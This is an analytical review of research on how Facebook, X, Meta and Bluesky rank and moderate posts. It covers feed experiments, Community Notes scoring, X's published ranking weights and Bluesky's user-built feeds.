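In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the vote. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. The comparison group was supposed to represent Facebook's normal feed, but for part of the study it received a feed with the emergency changes.

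To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the advantage that Guess and colleagues had found for the ranked feed.

Rough arithmetic suggests how large that part could be. If the untrustworthy share of the newest-first feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. That is still lower than the newest-first feed's share, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, or larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy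 sources differently. Guess and colleagues relied on repeated reports against whoever posted the material, while Bagchi and colleagues used published ratings of news outlets.

In a reply in *Science*, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, according to the ADM+S Centre. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News, a legal news service, reported.

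The criticism applies most directly to the findings about what people saw. Nobody knows whether the result on attitudes would have been different, though Bagchi and colleagues suspect that some of the other findings would not hold if the study were repeated. They also note that the public still doesn't know the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed could, in principle, improve it only for the length of the study.

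### Turning X's ranking on, and then off

An experiment on X did not need the company's cooperation, because users could already switch between the ranked feed and the newest-first feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished the experiment. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

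Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. This gave the researchers about 268,000 posts for each setting, from the same people's feeds.

| | Newest first | X's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
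| Posts with a conservative leaning | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Posts with a liberal leaning | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The gap in likes partly reflects the age of the posts, since a ten-minute-old post has had little time to collect any. The biggest change in whose posts appear was for news outlets, which lost more than half their space under ranking. Most of that space went to entertainers and the rest to activists.

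Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the newest-first feed, so the researchers could test switching in each direction separately. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their answers shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

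After seven weeks, people who gave up the ranked feed showed no detectable difference in opinion from people who kept it. The group that gave it up was three times the size of the one in which ranking had shifted opinions, so the sample was large enough to find an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. Among participants whose accounts the researchers could examine, 11.7% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on newest-first order. The researchers also worked out what the movers would now see under the "Following" tab. The share of posts by conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of those who had never moved. Someone who turns the ranking off may therefore still have a feed that it helped to shape, because they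 keep following accounts they added while it was on.

This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, since they only switched the ranking off. For Facebook it remains a conjecture, because nobody has published a test of switching the ranking on. The X result also has another possible explanation. People on newest-first order had deliberately chosen it, and were on average older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such traits and got the same pattern, but could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a liking for control. The shift in opinion also seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

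The findings come from one summer on X, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. They do not show that anyone set out to favour conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study which found that Twitter's ranking gave more prominence to right-wing posts long before Musk bought the company.

### What readers click and what they say they want

In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited its ranking without changing anybody's feed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, without saying which feed it came from.

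Users saw more anger in the ranked tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and readers said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. The differences were in the same direction when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets.

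Each person also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall than the newest-first ones, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Readers seem to engage with political tweets they would rather not be shown, which is another reason to doubt that a personalised feed simply reflects its user.

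Milli and colleagues then made a third feed by taking the roughly twenty tweets and keeping the ten that each person most wanted. This feed was calmer and less partisan than the ranked one, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. So asking people what they want also favors some posts over others, as the different ordering rules did in the five-post example.

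The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and a snapshot of ten tweets cannot show the effects of months of reading. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, so it could not include civil posts from opponents if neither of the other feeds contained any.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people reorder their own X feeds by choosing how much weight to give each of 19 values that psychologists use, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labelled posts for the values they express, and software ranked them according to each user's weights. The researchers compared 188 of the resulting feeds with X's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.06, which means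 that any two posts had about a 53% chance of appearing in the same order in both feeds, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could usually tell which feed followed their chosen values, but they found it harder as they adjusted more values at once. These results do not show that people would be happier with the reordered feeds.

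### Moving posts without removing them

Switching off the whole ranking changes many things at once, so it is hard to know which of them matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report a more targeted experiment that moved only hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 American users of X, all Democrats or Republicans, during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that caught their "For You" feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight traits, including animosity towards a party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these traits counted as hostile.

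After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for seven days. For one group, it moved hostile posts much further down. For another, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, copied from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension left as they were.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American party hostility. The margins of error are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. In the final version, published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity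 in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they put the shift at two points and found no detectable difference between the parties.

People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and people who saw more reported more, but these effects had disappeared by the survey the day after the experiment. The researchers did not follow anyone after that, so the change in feelings towards the other party may have faded too. Participants all used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of political content.

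The researchers deleted no posts in this experiment. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News, a university news site, that the team had been careful about this because "there might be censorship concerns". Yet the group whose feeds demoted the posts saw 91% fewer of them than its control group did. Anyone who kept scrolling would have reached them, but few people went that far. This is good evidence for Brown's view that hiding a post thoroughly is much like deleting it, at least for readers. About three quarters of all participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

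The Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues isolates the effect of position more cleanly, because different people saw the same sets of ten posts in different orders. Showing some participants vote and comment counts had no detectable effect on what they chose. Across all sets, the top position received 13.3% of the choices, the seventh 8.3% and the tenth 9.0%. If position made no difference, each would have received about 10%.

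In the same study, an interest in a post's topic raised the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, while a place in the lower half of the screen cut them by about 40%. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.6 gives 0.84, so a post on a favourite subject in the lower half has somewhat worse odds than an otherwise equally appealing post on another subject at the top. Coming from a favourite discussion board roughly doubled a post's odds, which more than made up for a low position.

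These results come from static screens of ten posts, and participants knew they had to choose at least one post from each screen. People can leave a real feed before they reach the tenth post, so position may well matter more there.

### A simulated network

Attention might concentrate on a few accounts even if no company ranked anything. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment by Salganik and others in which people chose songs from a ranked chart. Seeing which songs were popular made those songs more popular, and quality only partly explained the outcome.

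Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, looked for the same process in an artificial social network of 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a profile drawn from an American election survey, including age, income, religion and politics. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked a random user, who could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers.

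In the basic version, users followed mostly people from their own party, and attention became extremely unequal, with a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of the reposts. The software chose the five posts from strangers largely by how many reposts they had. This is a crude form of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg describe the network as having no recommendation algorithm.

The fairer test is another run, in which the strangers' posts appeared newest first. Larooij and Törnberg measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of them. Newest-first order cut it from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. These are large drops, but considerable concentration remained. The most popular user still had 56 followers, when the average was about 7. If the same users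 had followed one another at random, the coefficient for followers would have been only about 0.21.

Reposting is probably the reason. A repost shows an author to people who do not follow that author, some of whom start following, and more followers lead to more reposts. This loop still operates, though more weakly, when posts appear newest first.

But the newest-first run also strengthened the link between extreme partisanship and popularity. A bridging rule that favoured empathetic and reasoned posts weakened that link and slightly increased ties across party lines, but it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. None of the six changes the researchers tried improved everything.

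These results are suggestive at best. Language models can be biased, and it is hard to check whether 500 of them behave like 500 people. The simulated users never got bored and left, as real users of newest-first feeds tend to do. Larooij and Törnberg found the same patterns when they repeated the basic version with two other language models, and they call their findings a starting point. The simulation probably understates the problem in one way, because it gave every user the same chance to act, whereas some people on real platforms post a hundred times as often as others.

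A newer and larger simulation included a test of position. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and tried three ways of drawing them to verified news. Moving news to prominent positions worked better than adding more of it or attaching a celebrity's name. The researchers, some of whom list Meta as their affiliation, checked their results for adding news against a study of real people, and the two agreed in direction. They did not check the result for position this way, but Chan and colleagues' experiment on real people makes it plausible.

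### What a comparison of feeds can show

Each of these studies compares one ordering rule with another. This is enough to show that the choice of rule matters, which answers the main factual question about platform design. The studies cannot measure how far any feed departs from neutrality, because every feed in them followed some rule.

X's ranking raised the conservative share of posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, so someone on the left can say that it favours conservatives. Someone on the right can answer that the newest-first feed showed more than two liberal posts for every conservative one, so the ranking only made a lopsided feed slightly less so. Both describe the data correctly. The newest-first proportions resulted from participants' choices of whom to follow and the habits of those accounts, so they are no more a natural measure of how much conservative speech there should be than the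 ranked proportions are.

The effect of a newest-first feed on the quality of what people see differs by platform. On Facebook, it showed people more untrustworthy material than ranking did. On Twitter, it spread less low-quality news than ranking did, according to a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos that Larooij and Törnberg cite. Sorting by time involves no judgment of quality, so how it compares with ranking depends on who is posting and how the company's own ranking works.

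The experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand readers, so authors keep writing for the ranked feed, where most of their audience is. Milli and colleagues point out that a newest-first feed therefore contains posts that the ranking has encouraged people to write. If a platform switched every user to newest-first order, publishers who had used outrage to attract comments might change tactics, most likely by posting more often. A trial on volunteers cannot detect this change, which could make the real effect of ranking larger or smaller than the measured one.

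The findings are also limited to a particular time and place. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not hold for X now. X has changed its ranking weights since Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment, so repeating it might give a different result.

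### Whom newest-first order favours

Newest-first order mainly benefits accounts that post often. In such a feed, an account's expected share of what a reader sees is its share of all the posts from accounts that reader follows. If a reader follows 49 friends who each post once a day and one newspaper that posts 50 times a day, the newspaper makes up 50 of the 99 posts. That is just over half the feed, although the newspaper is only one of the 50 accounts the reader chose to follow.

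Timing also affects which posts this reader sees. If the reader looks at ten posts per visit, and people post evenly around the clock, a post stays among the newest ten for about two hours and 25 minutes (ten ninety-ninths of a day). A reader who checks at lunch will miss what a friend posted at breakfast. If the reader follows ten times as many accounts in the same proportions, the window shrinks to under 15 minutes. This rule disadvantages people in distant time zones and people whose jobs keep them from posting during the day. Publishers can avoid the problem with scheduling software.

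News outlets tend to publish all day, which may help explain why they made up more than a quarter of X's newest-first feed. But X's ranking also seems to demote their posts, which may account for part of the gap between the ranked and newest-first feeds.

A feed limited to accounts the reader already follows also favors established accounts, because a stranger can reach that reader only through reposts. A ranked feed can introduce someone with no followers. Newest-first order may therefore be harder on a new writer, even if a campaigner who fears that the company will demote her would prefer it.

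Sorting posts by time can determine who is heard, whether or not it is also a form of speech by the company. On X, switching to it raised news outlets' share of posts in the feed from about one in nine to more than one in four. Some American judges have seen no message in sorting by time, as discussed later with the cases on California's limits on feeds for minors.

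## X and Meta after they promised to manage speech less

X and Meta, whose feeds these researchers tested, have both said they will interfere less with what people say. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, after criticising it for restricting lawful speech. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had been making too many mistakes and would return to its roots in free expression. Both companies kept their ranked feeds, so they are a fair test of how much control remains when a company tries to use less of it.

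### Freedom of speech, not freedom of reach

Musk announced in November 2022 that hateful posts on X would lose their reach and advertising. "You won't find the tweet unless you specifically seek it out", he wrote. The researcher Renée DiResta had already argued in a 2018 essay that a right to speak is not a right to have software spread what one says.

In April 2023, Twitter said that if a post seemed to break its rule on hateful conduct, it might make the post harder to find, attach a public label naming the rule, and keep advertisements away from it. This would give the company options besides leaving a post up or taking it down. Authors could object to a label, but the company did not promise to answer them.

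X's *California Terms of Service Report*, which covers the second half of 2024, sorts posts into those that remain, those X restricts and those it removes. Restricting a post can mean leaving it out of search results, trends and recommendations. X treats some rule-breaking posts by politicians similarly. It leaves them up behind a notice that readers can click through, limits likes, reposts and sharing, and does not recommend them.

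Deletion removes a post for everyone, so nobody can quote it, answer it or show it to a journalist. A restricted post can still be opened by anyone who has the link. That matters much more to an author with a large following than to a newcomer, whose readers nearly all have to come from search and recommendations.

The only figures on the policy's early effect come from X. According to its *Freedom of Speech Not Reach* (2023), the company labelled more than 700,000 posts in about three months, and these got 81% less reach than posts that broke no rules. X was comparing different posts, so some of the gap may be due to their content rather than the restriction. More than a third of the users whose posts were labelled deleted them after X told them about the restriction. If those users had as many labelled posts each as the others did, they deleted more than 230,000 posts that X had left up.

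NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, replied that making posts harder to find is still censorship. It has a point about the effect on readers. But Twitter also said in its statement that it already limited the visibility of posts, and admitted that it had not been open about doing so. Musk's company inherited this power and promised to disclose when it used it.

X was slow to tell users when it limited their reach. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 an X designer previewed a notice telling users that a label on their account "may impact its reach", nine months after Musk had said such a feature was on its way. In August 2026 X began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a summary of the labels X has applied to them over the past month. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's reading of the code, reports that the software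 that ranks replies exempts some accounts from the label but can still give their replies a score of zero, so the new page would have no label to show them.

X also dropped some restrictions. Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* compares versions of X's election rules. Under the older version, X would label misleading posts and limit their reach. The newer one relies mainly on Community Notes, short corrections written by users, and reserves a special label for critical cases. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on X's code, that label can confine a post to its author's own page.

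### What X has published of its code

Musk has responded to suspicion about all this by publishing the ranking code. He said in March 2023 that anyone interested would be able to work out what X was likely to show users. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantial updates to that release, in July 2023 and September 2025, though Social Media Today complains that X never updated it. Musk had spoken of changes every 24 to 48 hours.

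The September 2025 version of X's released code contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero. The release omitted the real values, the ranking models and Grok's instructions for labeling posts. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such gaps in code that was still in use. One label recorded whether Grok judged a post to be left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X used this label only to track statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this. However, the software could log how many posts of each kind it had served to each user.

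In January 2026 X published a rewritten system, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release did little to help anyone understand the live platform. The August release addressed much of this criticism. It added the working weights, the visibility filters and the code that trains the model, and made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

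Antipov lists penalties in the August weights of −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting and −234 for reporting the post. Some users concluded that one report wiped out 468 likes. X corrected them the next day, explaining that each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that a given reader will take the action. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a reader will report a post, the penalty is 0.234, enough to cancel a 47% chance of a like.

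X changes these numbers often. Mick, who tracks each release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that X changed the "not interested" penalty four times between August and early December, ending at −55.72. The penalty grew in absolute terms, but the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79.

Outsiders still can't tell whether X runs the code it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to release the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to compare it with the live system. Until someone makes that comparison, the weights are good evidence of what X can adjust but weaker evidence of what it does on a given day.

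### Whom X has boosted and demoted

X's best-documented favouritism was toward paying users. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. A subscriber's post that scored 0.2 with a follower would therefore rise to 0.8 and outrank a non-subscriber's post that scored 0.7. The 2025 version no longer applies these multipliers. Its ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input, but how much this affects ranking is not clear from the release.

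The claims about Musk's own posts are harder to settle. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2023 that he was angry when a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than his, and that engineers then multiplied his posts' scores by 1,000. Just Security's *Curating Cyberspace* treats the episode as an established abuse of the platform. The report relies on people inside the company, but their account is specific and fits what happened that week, when many users found their feeds full of his posts.

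The Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic suggested, on weaker evidence, that X changed its ranking in July 2024. They found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from about 13 July, more than for other prominent accounts they tracked. But Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, about half an hour after a gunman shot at Trump, and interest in Musk's posts would probably have jumped under any ranking rule.

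X has also acted against rivals. In August 2023 the Washington Post found that X was delaying links to the *New York Times*, Facebook, Bluesky and several other sites by about five seconds, long enough to make some people give up. X removed the delay after reporters asked about it. X's 2023 code had settings for filtering out "competitor" accounts and links, according to Bekavac and Mayer, but the 2025 version does not use them. Their presence in the code does not prove that X ever switched them on.

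Other boosts are open and arguably benign. In May 2026 X (2026) wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and left the work to its model. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that in July X gave priority to posts by people who follow each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for an original post by a mutual follower, so a predicted reply counts four times as much. The same code can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place in a feed. This helps newcomers in a way that newest-first order would not, but an employee had to decide to help them and choose the cutoff of 1,000. By December, according to Mick, the cutoff was 50,000.

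Mick also reports new labels for posts that appear to beg for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. A switch is missing from the public code, so the penalty may not be live yet. If it is, whether a post loses its most valuable points depends on Grok's estimate of the author's motives.

### Meta's weights and defaults

Meta has not published its ranking code. Much of what outsiders know about its weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to journalists in 2021.

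According to the Wall Street Journal's account of those documents, Facebook's 2018 change gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. The company said this favoured "meaningful" contact between people, but an angry argument under a post could earn as many points as a conversation between friends.

The Washington Post reported that Facebook's ranking system at first counted an angry reaction as five likes, the same as the other emoji reactions. Facebook cut anger to four likes in 2018, cut all the reactions to one and a half in 2020, and set anger to zero that September. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reaction would have scored 0.30 under the first rule and 0.10 under the last. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were about as active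 as before. So Facebook had boosted posts that drew anger for about three years without needing to do so to keep people on the site.

Meta made a similar series of adjustments to political content. Early in 2021, weeks after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Facebook began testing feeds with less political content, saying that users had asked for it. It gradually gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and by 2023 had replaced them with the survey-based signals described earlier. In 2024 Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X, stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow unless the user changed a setting. Meta defined political posts as those potentially related to "laws, elections, or social topics". That definition, which software had to apply millions of times a day, covers almost any campaigner and would also cover a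 cookery writer who mentioned the price of school lunches.

Meta reversed course in January 2025 with an announcement called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. It put politics back into feeds and recommendations and changed the default setting to match. It ended its American fact-checking programme, under which it had reduced the reach of posts that independent organisations rated false. It limited automatic scanning mainly to serious violations such as terrorism, child abuse, drugs and fraud, and acted on lesser ones only after users reported them. It also loosened its rules on immigration and gender, and its revised policy on hateful conduct expressly allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation".

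Meta had to decide how its software would score political posts, and what the default would be, both when it demoted them and when it restored them. The exception on mental illness is the same sort of choice in the written rules, since it allows one kind of insult and leaves others banned. But once Meta scores a post about an election like a post about football, it no longer needs a classifier to single out speech by its subject. Someone who objects to companies treating political speech as a special problem could reasonably call that an improvement.

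### How Community Notes picks a note

Both companies now present Community Notes as a way for users, rather than staff or experts, to add context to misleading posts. The system predates Musk's purchase of Twitter. The company began testing it as Birdwatch in January 2021, and it reached users worldwide in December 2022 (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, *Beyond Community Notes*, 2026). Volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and software then selects which notes the public sees.

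It does not count votes. X's published method models each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating across the system and iᵤ is how generous this rater usually is. The software places each rater on a scale, fᵤ, worked out from the notes they have rated helpful before, which in practice tends to run from left to right. The note has a position on the same scale, fₙ. The term that matters is iₙ, the helpfulness left over once the model has accounted for raters liking notes from their own side. X generally publishes a note if iₙ reaches 0.40.

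Suppose the average rating μ is 0.25, every rater is equally generous, and the two camps are at −1 and +1. Then iₙ is the midpoint between the two camps' approval, minus 0.25, ignoring a correction the real software makes for small numbers of ratings.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Plain average | iₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 900 raters, 90% approve | 100 raters, 30% approve | 84% | 0.35 | Hidden |
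| Note B | 500 raters, 70% approve | 500 raters, 70% approve | 70% | 0.45 | Published |

Note A is more popular but stays hidden. This protects the system against a large, organised faction, which is why many researchers admire it. But a correct note also stays hidden when one camp refuses to accept it, which is most likely on the subjects people fight over. During the 2024 American election campaign, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that Musk had sued, examined 283 misleading posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X was not showing the note to all users in 74% of cases. The group chose the posts and judged the accuracy itself, but its result is what one would expect from the formula.

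Community Notes is therefore another ordering rule, close to the bridging rule in the example of the five posts. Its designers chose agreement across camps rather than expertise or a majority vote, and they set the threshold at 0.40. X publishes the code, the notes and the ratings, so anyone can rerun the selection. According to Lloyd and colleagues, Meta, TikTok and YouTube built their versions on X's algorithm but publish neither code nor data.

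### What changed for users

Notes slow the spread of the posts they appear on. A 2025 paper by Slaughter, Ugander, Saveski and a colleague compared posts on X that received a note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note was attached, but only by about a tenth over a post's whole life, because most people had seen the post before the note appeared. X could narrow that gap by requiring less agreement among raters before it publishes a note, but it would then publish more notes that one side rejects.

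The most careful study of the wider effect of Musk's changes is by Hickey, Burghardt and colleagues, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. They followed English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 and found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before. Likes on hateful posts doubled, which suggests that more people were seeing them. But the rise began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers say they cannot attribute it to any particular policy. The increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that limits on reach were containing hateful posts, though the rate might have been even higher without those limits.

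In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistaken removals and other enforcement errors in the United States had fallen by about half. It also said that bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. If those figures are right, the company traded a small rise in abuse for a large drop in errors. The figures don't show who received the abuse, and a rise that is small across all views could be large for the groups that the new rules protect less.

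### Which powers the companies gave up

X and Meta argue that deleting a post is the most complete control anyone can have over another person's speech, so a company that deletes less controls less. Meta also estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Since it was removing millions of posts a day, that would mean hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals daily.

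X and Meta did give up some control over speech. In the United States, Meta stopped demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and said it would not demote posts for having Community Notes. Staff no longer choose who writes the corrections. On X, suspensions for hateful conduct fell from about 105,000 in the second half of 2021 to about 2,400 in the first half of 2024. People can now post opinions that the old rules forbade, which is a gain in freedom of speech on almost any definition.

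X and Meta still remove posts and accounts. X suspended about 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, up from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022, mostly for child sexual exploitation rather than for opinions. Both companies also still decide the order in which users see posts, which matters more to everyone else. Meta now leaves up some posts it would once have deleted, so its ranking system, rather than a moderator, determines whether people see them.

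The companies also kept the power to change their ranking rules. Meta showed people less political content in 2021 and more again in 2025, and the users whose audiences shrank and then grew had no vote in either decision. X revised its weights several times in the autumn of 2026. People on both platforms can choose a newest-first feed, and a few will find the settings that adjust how much politics they see, but neither company lets them replace its ranking rule with their own.

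## Bluesky and feeds chosen by users

Bluesky, a network for short public posts similar to X, lets people replace the ranking rule. Since 2023 its users have been able to subscribe to feeds that other people build, and they can also subscribe to moderation services that others run. By September 2026 it had over 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds, according to Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. They describe Bluesky as the first large-scale version of an arrangement that scholars had mostly just written about before.

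### Who does what

On Facebook, one company stores the posts, decides which may stay, ranks them and designs the screen. Bluesky divides this work among several parties through the AT Protocol, an open set of technical rules that lets programs written by different people exchange posts.

1. The server that holds her account stores the post. Anyone can run such a server, and she can move her account to another one and keep her followers.
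2. A relay, a program that copies new posts from all the servers it knows of, adds her post to a public stream.
3. A feed maker's software reads the stream and applies the maker's rule. The rule for a gardening feed might be to keep every post that contains the word "tomato" and show the newest first.
4. Labellers, which are separate moderation services, may attach labels to her post, such as "spam" or "AI-generated image". Readers who subscribe to a labeller choose whether to hide posts with a given label, put them behind a warning, or ignore the label. Feed makers can use the labels too, to keep posts out.
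5. When a reader opens the gardening feed, Bluesky's servers request an ordered list of posts from the maker's software. They drop any that the company has taken down or whose authors the reader has blocked, and the app displays the rest.

In principle an outsider could do any of these jobs, but Bluesky's company still does most of them. In 2024 its servers held 98.9% of users' data. The company can take down a post or suspend an account, and users of its app cannot unsubscribe from its moderation service. It runs its own feed, Discover, and decides how prominently the app shows other feeds. The app has no tool for building feeds, so people who make feeds rely on outside tools, although the company is testing an AI-assisted one separately from the main app.

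### From email to middleware

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argued for this kind of arrangement in *Protocols, Not Platforms*, a 2019 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. One of his models was email, where people with accounts at rival companies can write to one another because the companies follow the same protocol. Anyone who dislikes a provider's spam filter can switch providers. Masnick wanted competing filters for social media too, applied to the same posts. People would not have to agree on one set of rules, and no single company could shut a speaker out everywhere. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay when he announced the project that became Bluesky, and Masnick now sits on Bluesky's board.

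In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed something similar for the existing large platforms. The group called it middleware, meaning independent software that ranks or filters posts for users in place of the platform. Facebook would still store everyone's posts, but competing firms would take over what the group called the editorial layer. A civil rights organisation might offer one version of the feed, and a company that caters to families another. Supporters also expect governments to find it harder to pressure many small curators than a few large companies.

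Masnick's plan requires a network built, or rebuilt, to be open. Middleware could in theory attach to a network whose owner would rather keep it closed, which is why lawmakers have taken an interest in it.

### The people who make the feeds

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make feeds on Bluesky and two who built popular feed-making tools. They recruited participants in 2025, mostly through posts on Bluesky. Three of the makers had feeds with more than 10,000 likes, and five had feeds with fewer than 100. In January 2026 the researchers also collected data on 88,302 custom feeds from 41,955 makers, including up to 500 recent posts from each feed. They did not interview readers.

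Some makers treat a feed as a way to deliver posts. They write a rule that collects posts on a subject and then leave it alone, an approach they described as "set it and forget it". People whose posts are collected may never learn that the feed exists. Other makers treat a feed as a meeting place, where they welcome newcomers, join in and deal with bad behaviour. One compared the job to that of a librarian who keeps people from yelling and makes sure the books go back on the right shelves.

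Most feeds seem to be hands-off, since in 67.5% of them the maker had written none of the recent posts. In the typical feed whose maker took part, a post averaged about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 1.6 in the typical feed whose maker did not. However, these counts cover the whole network, not just the feed, so the makers' participation may not have caused the difference. Makers may be more inclined to take part where the conversation is already lively.

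Twenty-one of the 24 makers used an outside tool such as SkyFeed or Graze, and most of their rules match keywords. This method is crude, since the tomato rule would let in a pizza review and miss a gardener who asks why her seedlings are wilting. Some makers also don't fully understand the compact code used to write the patterns, so one of them makes as few changes as possible.

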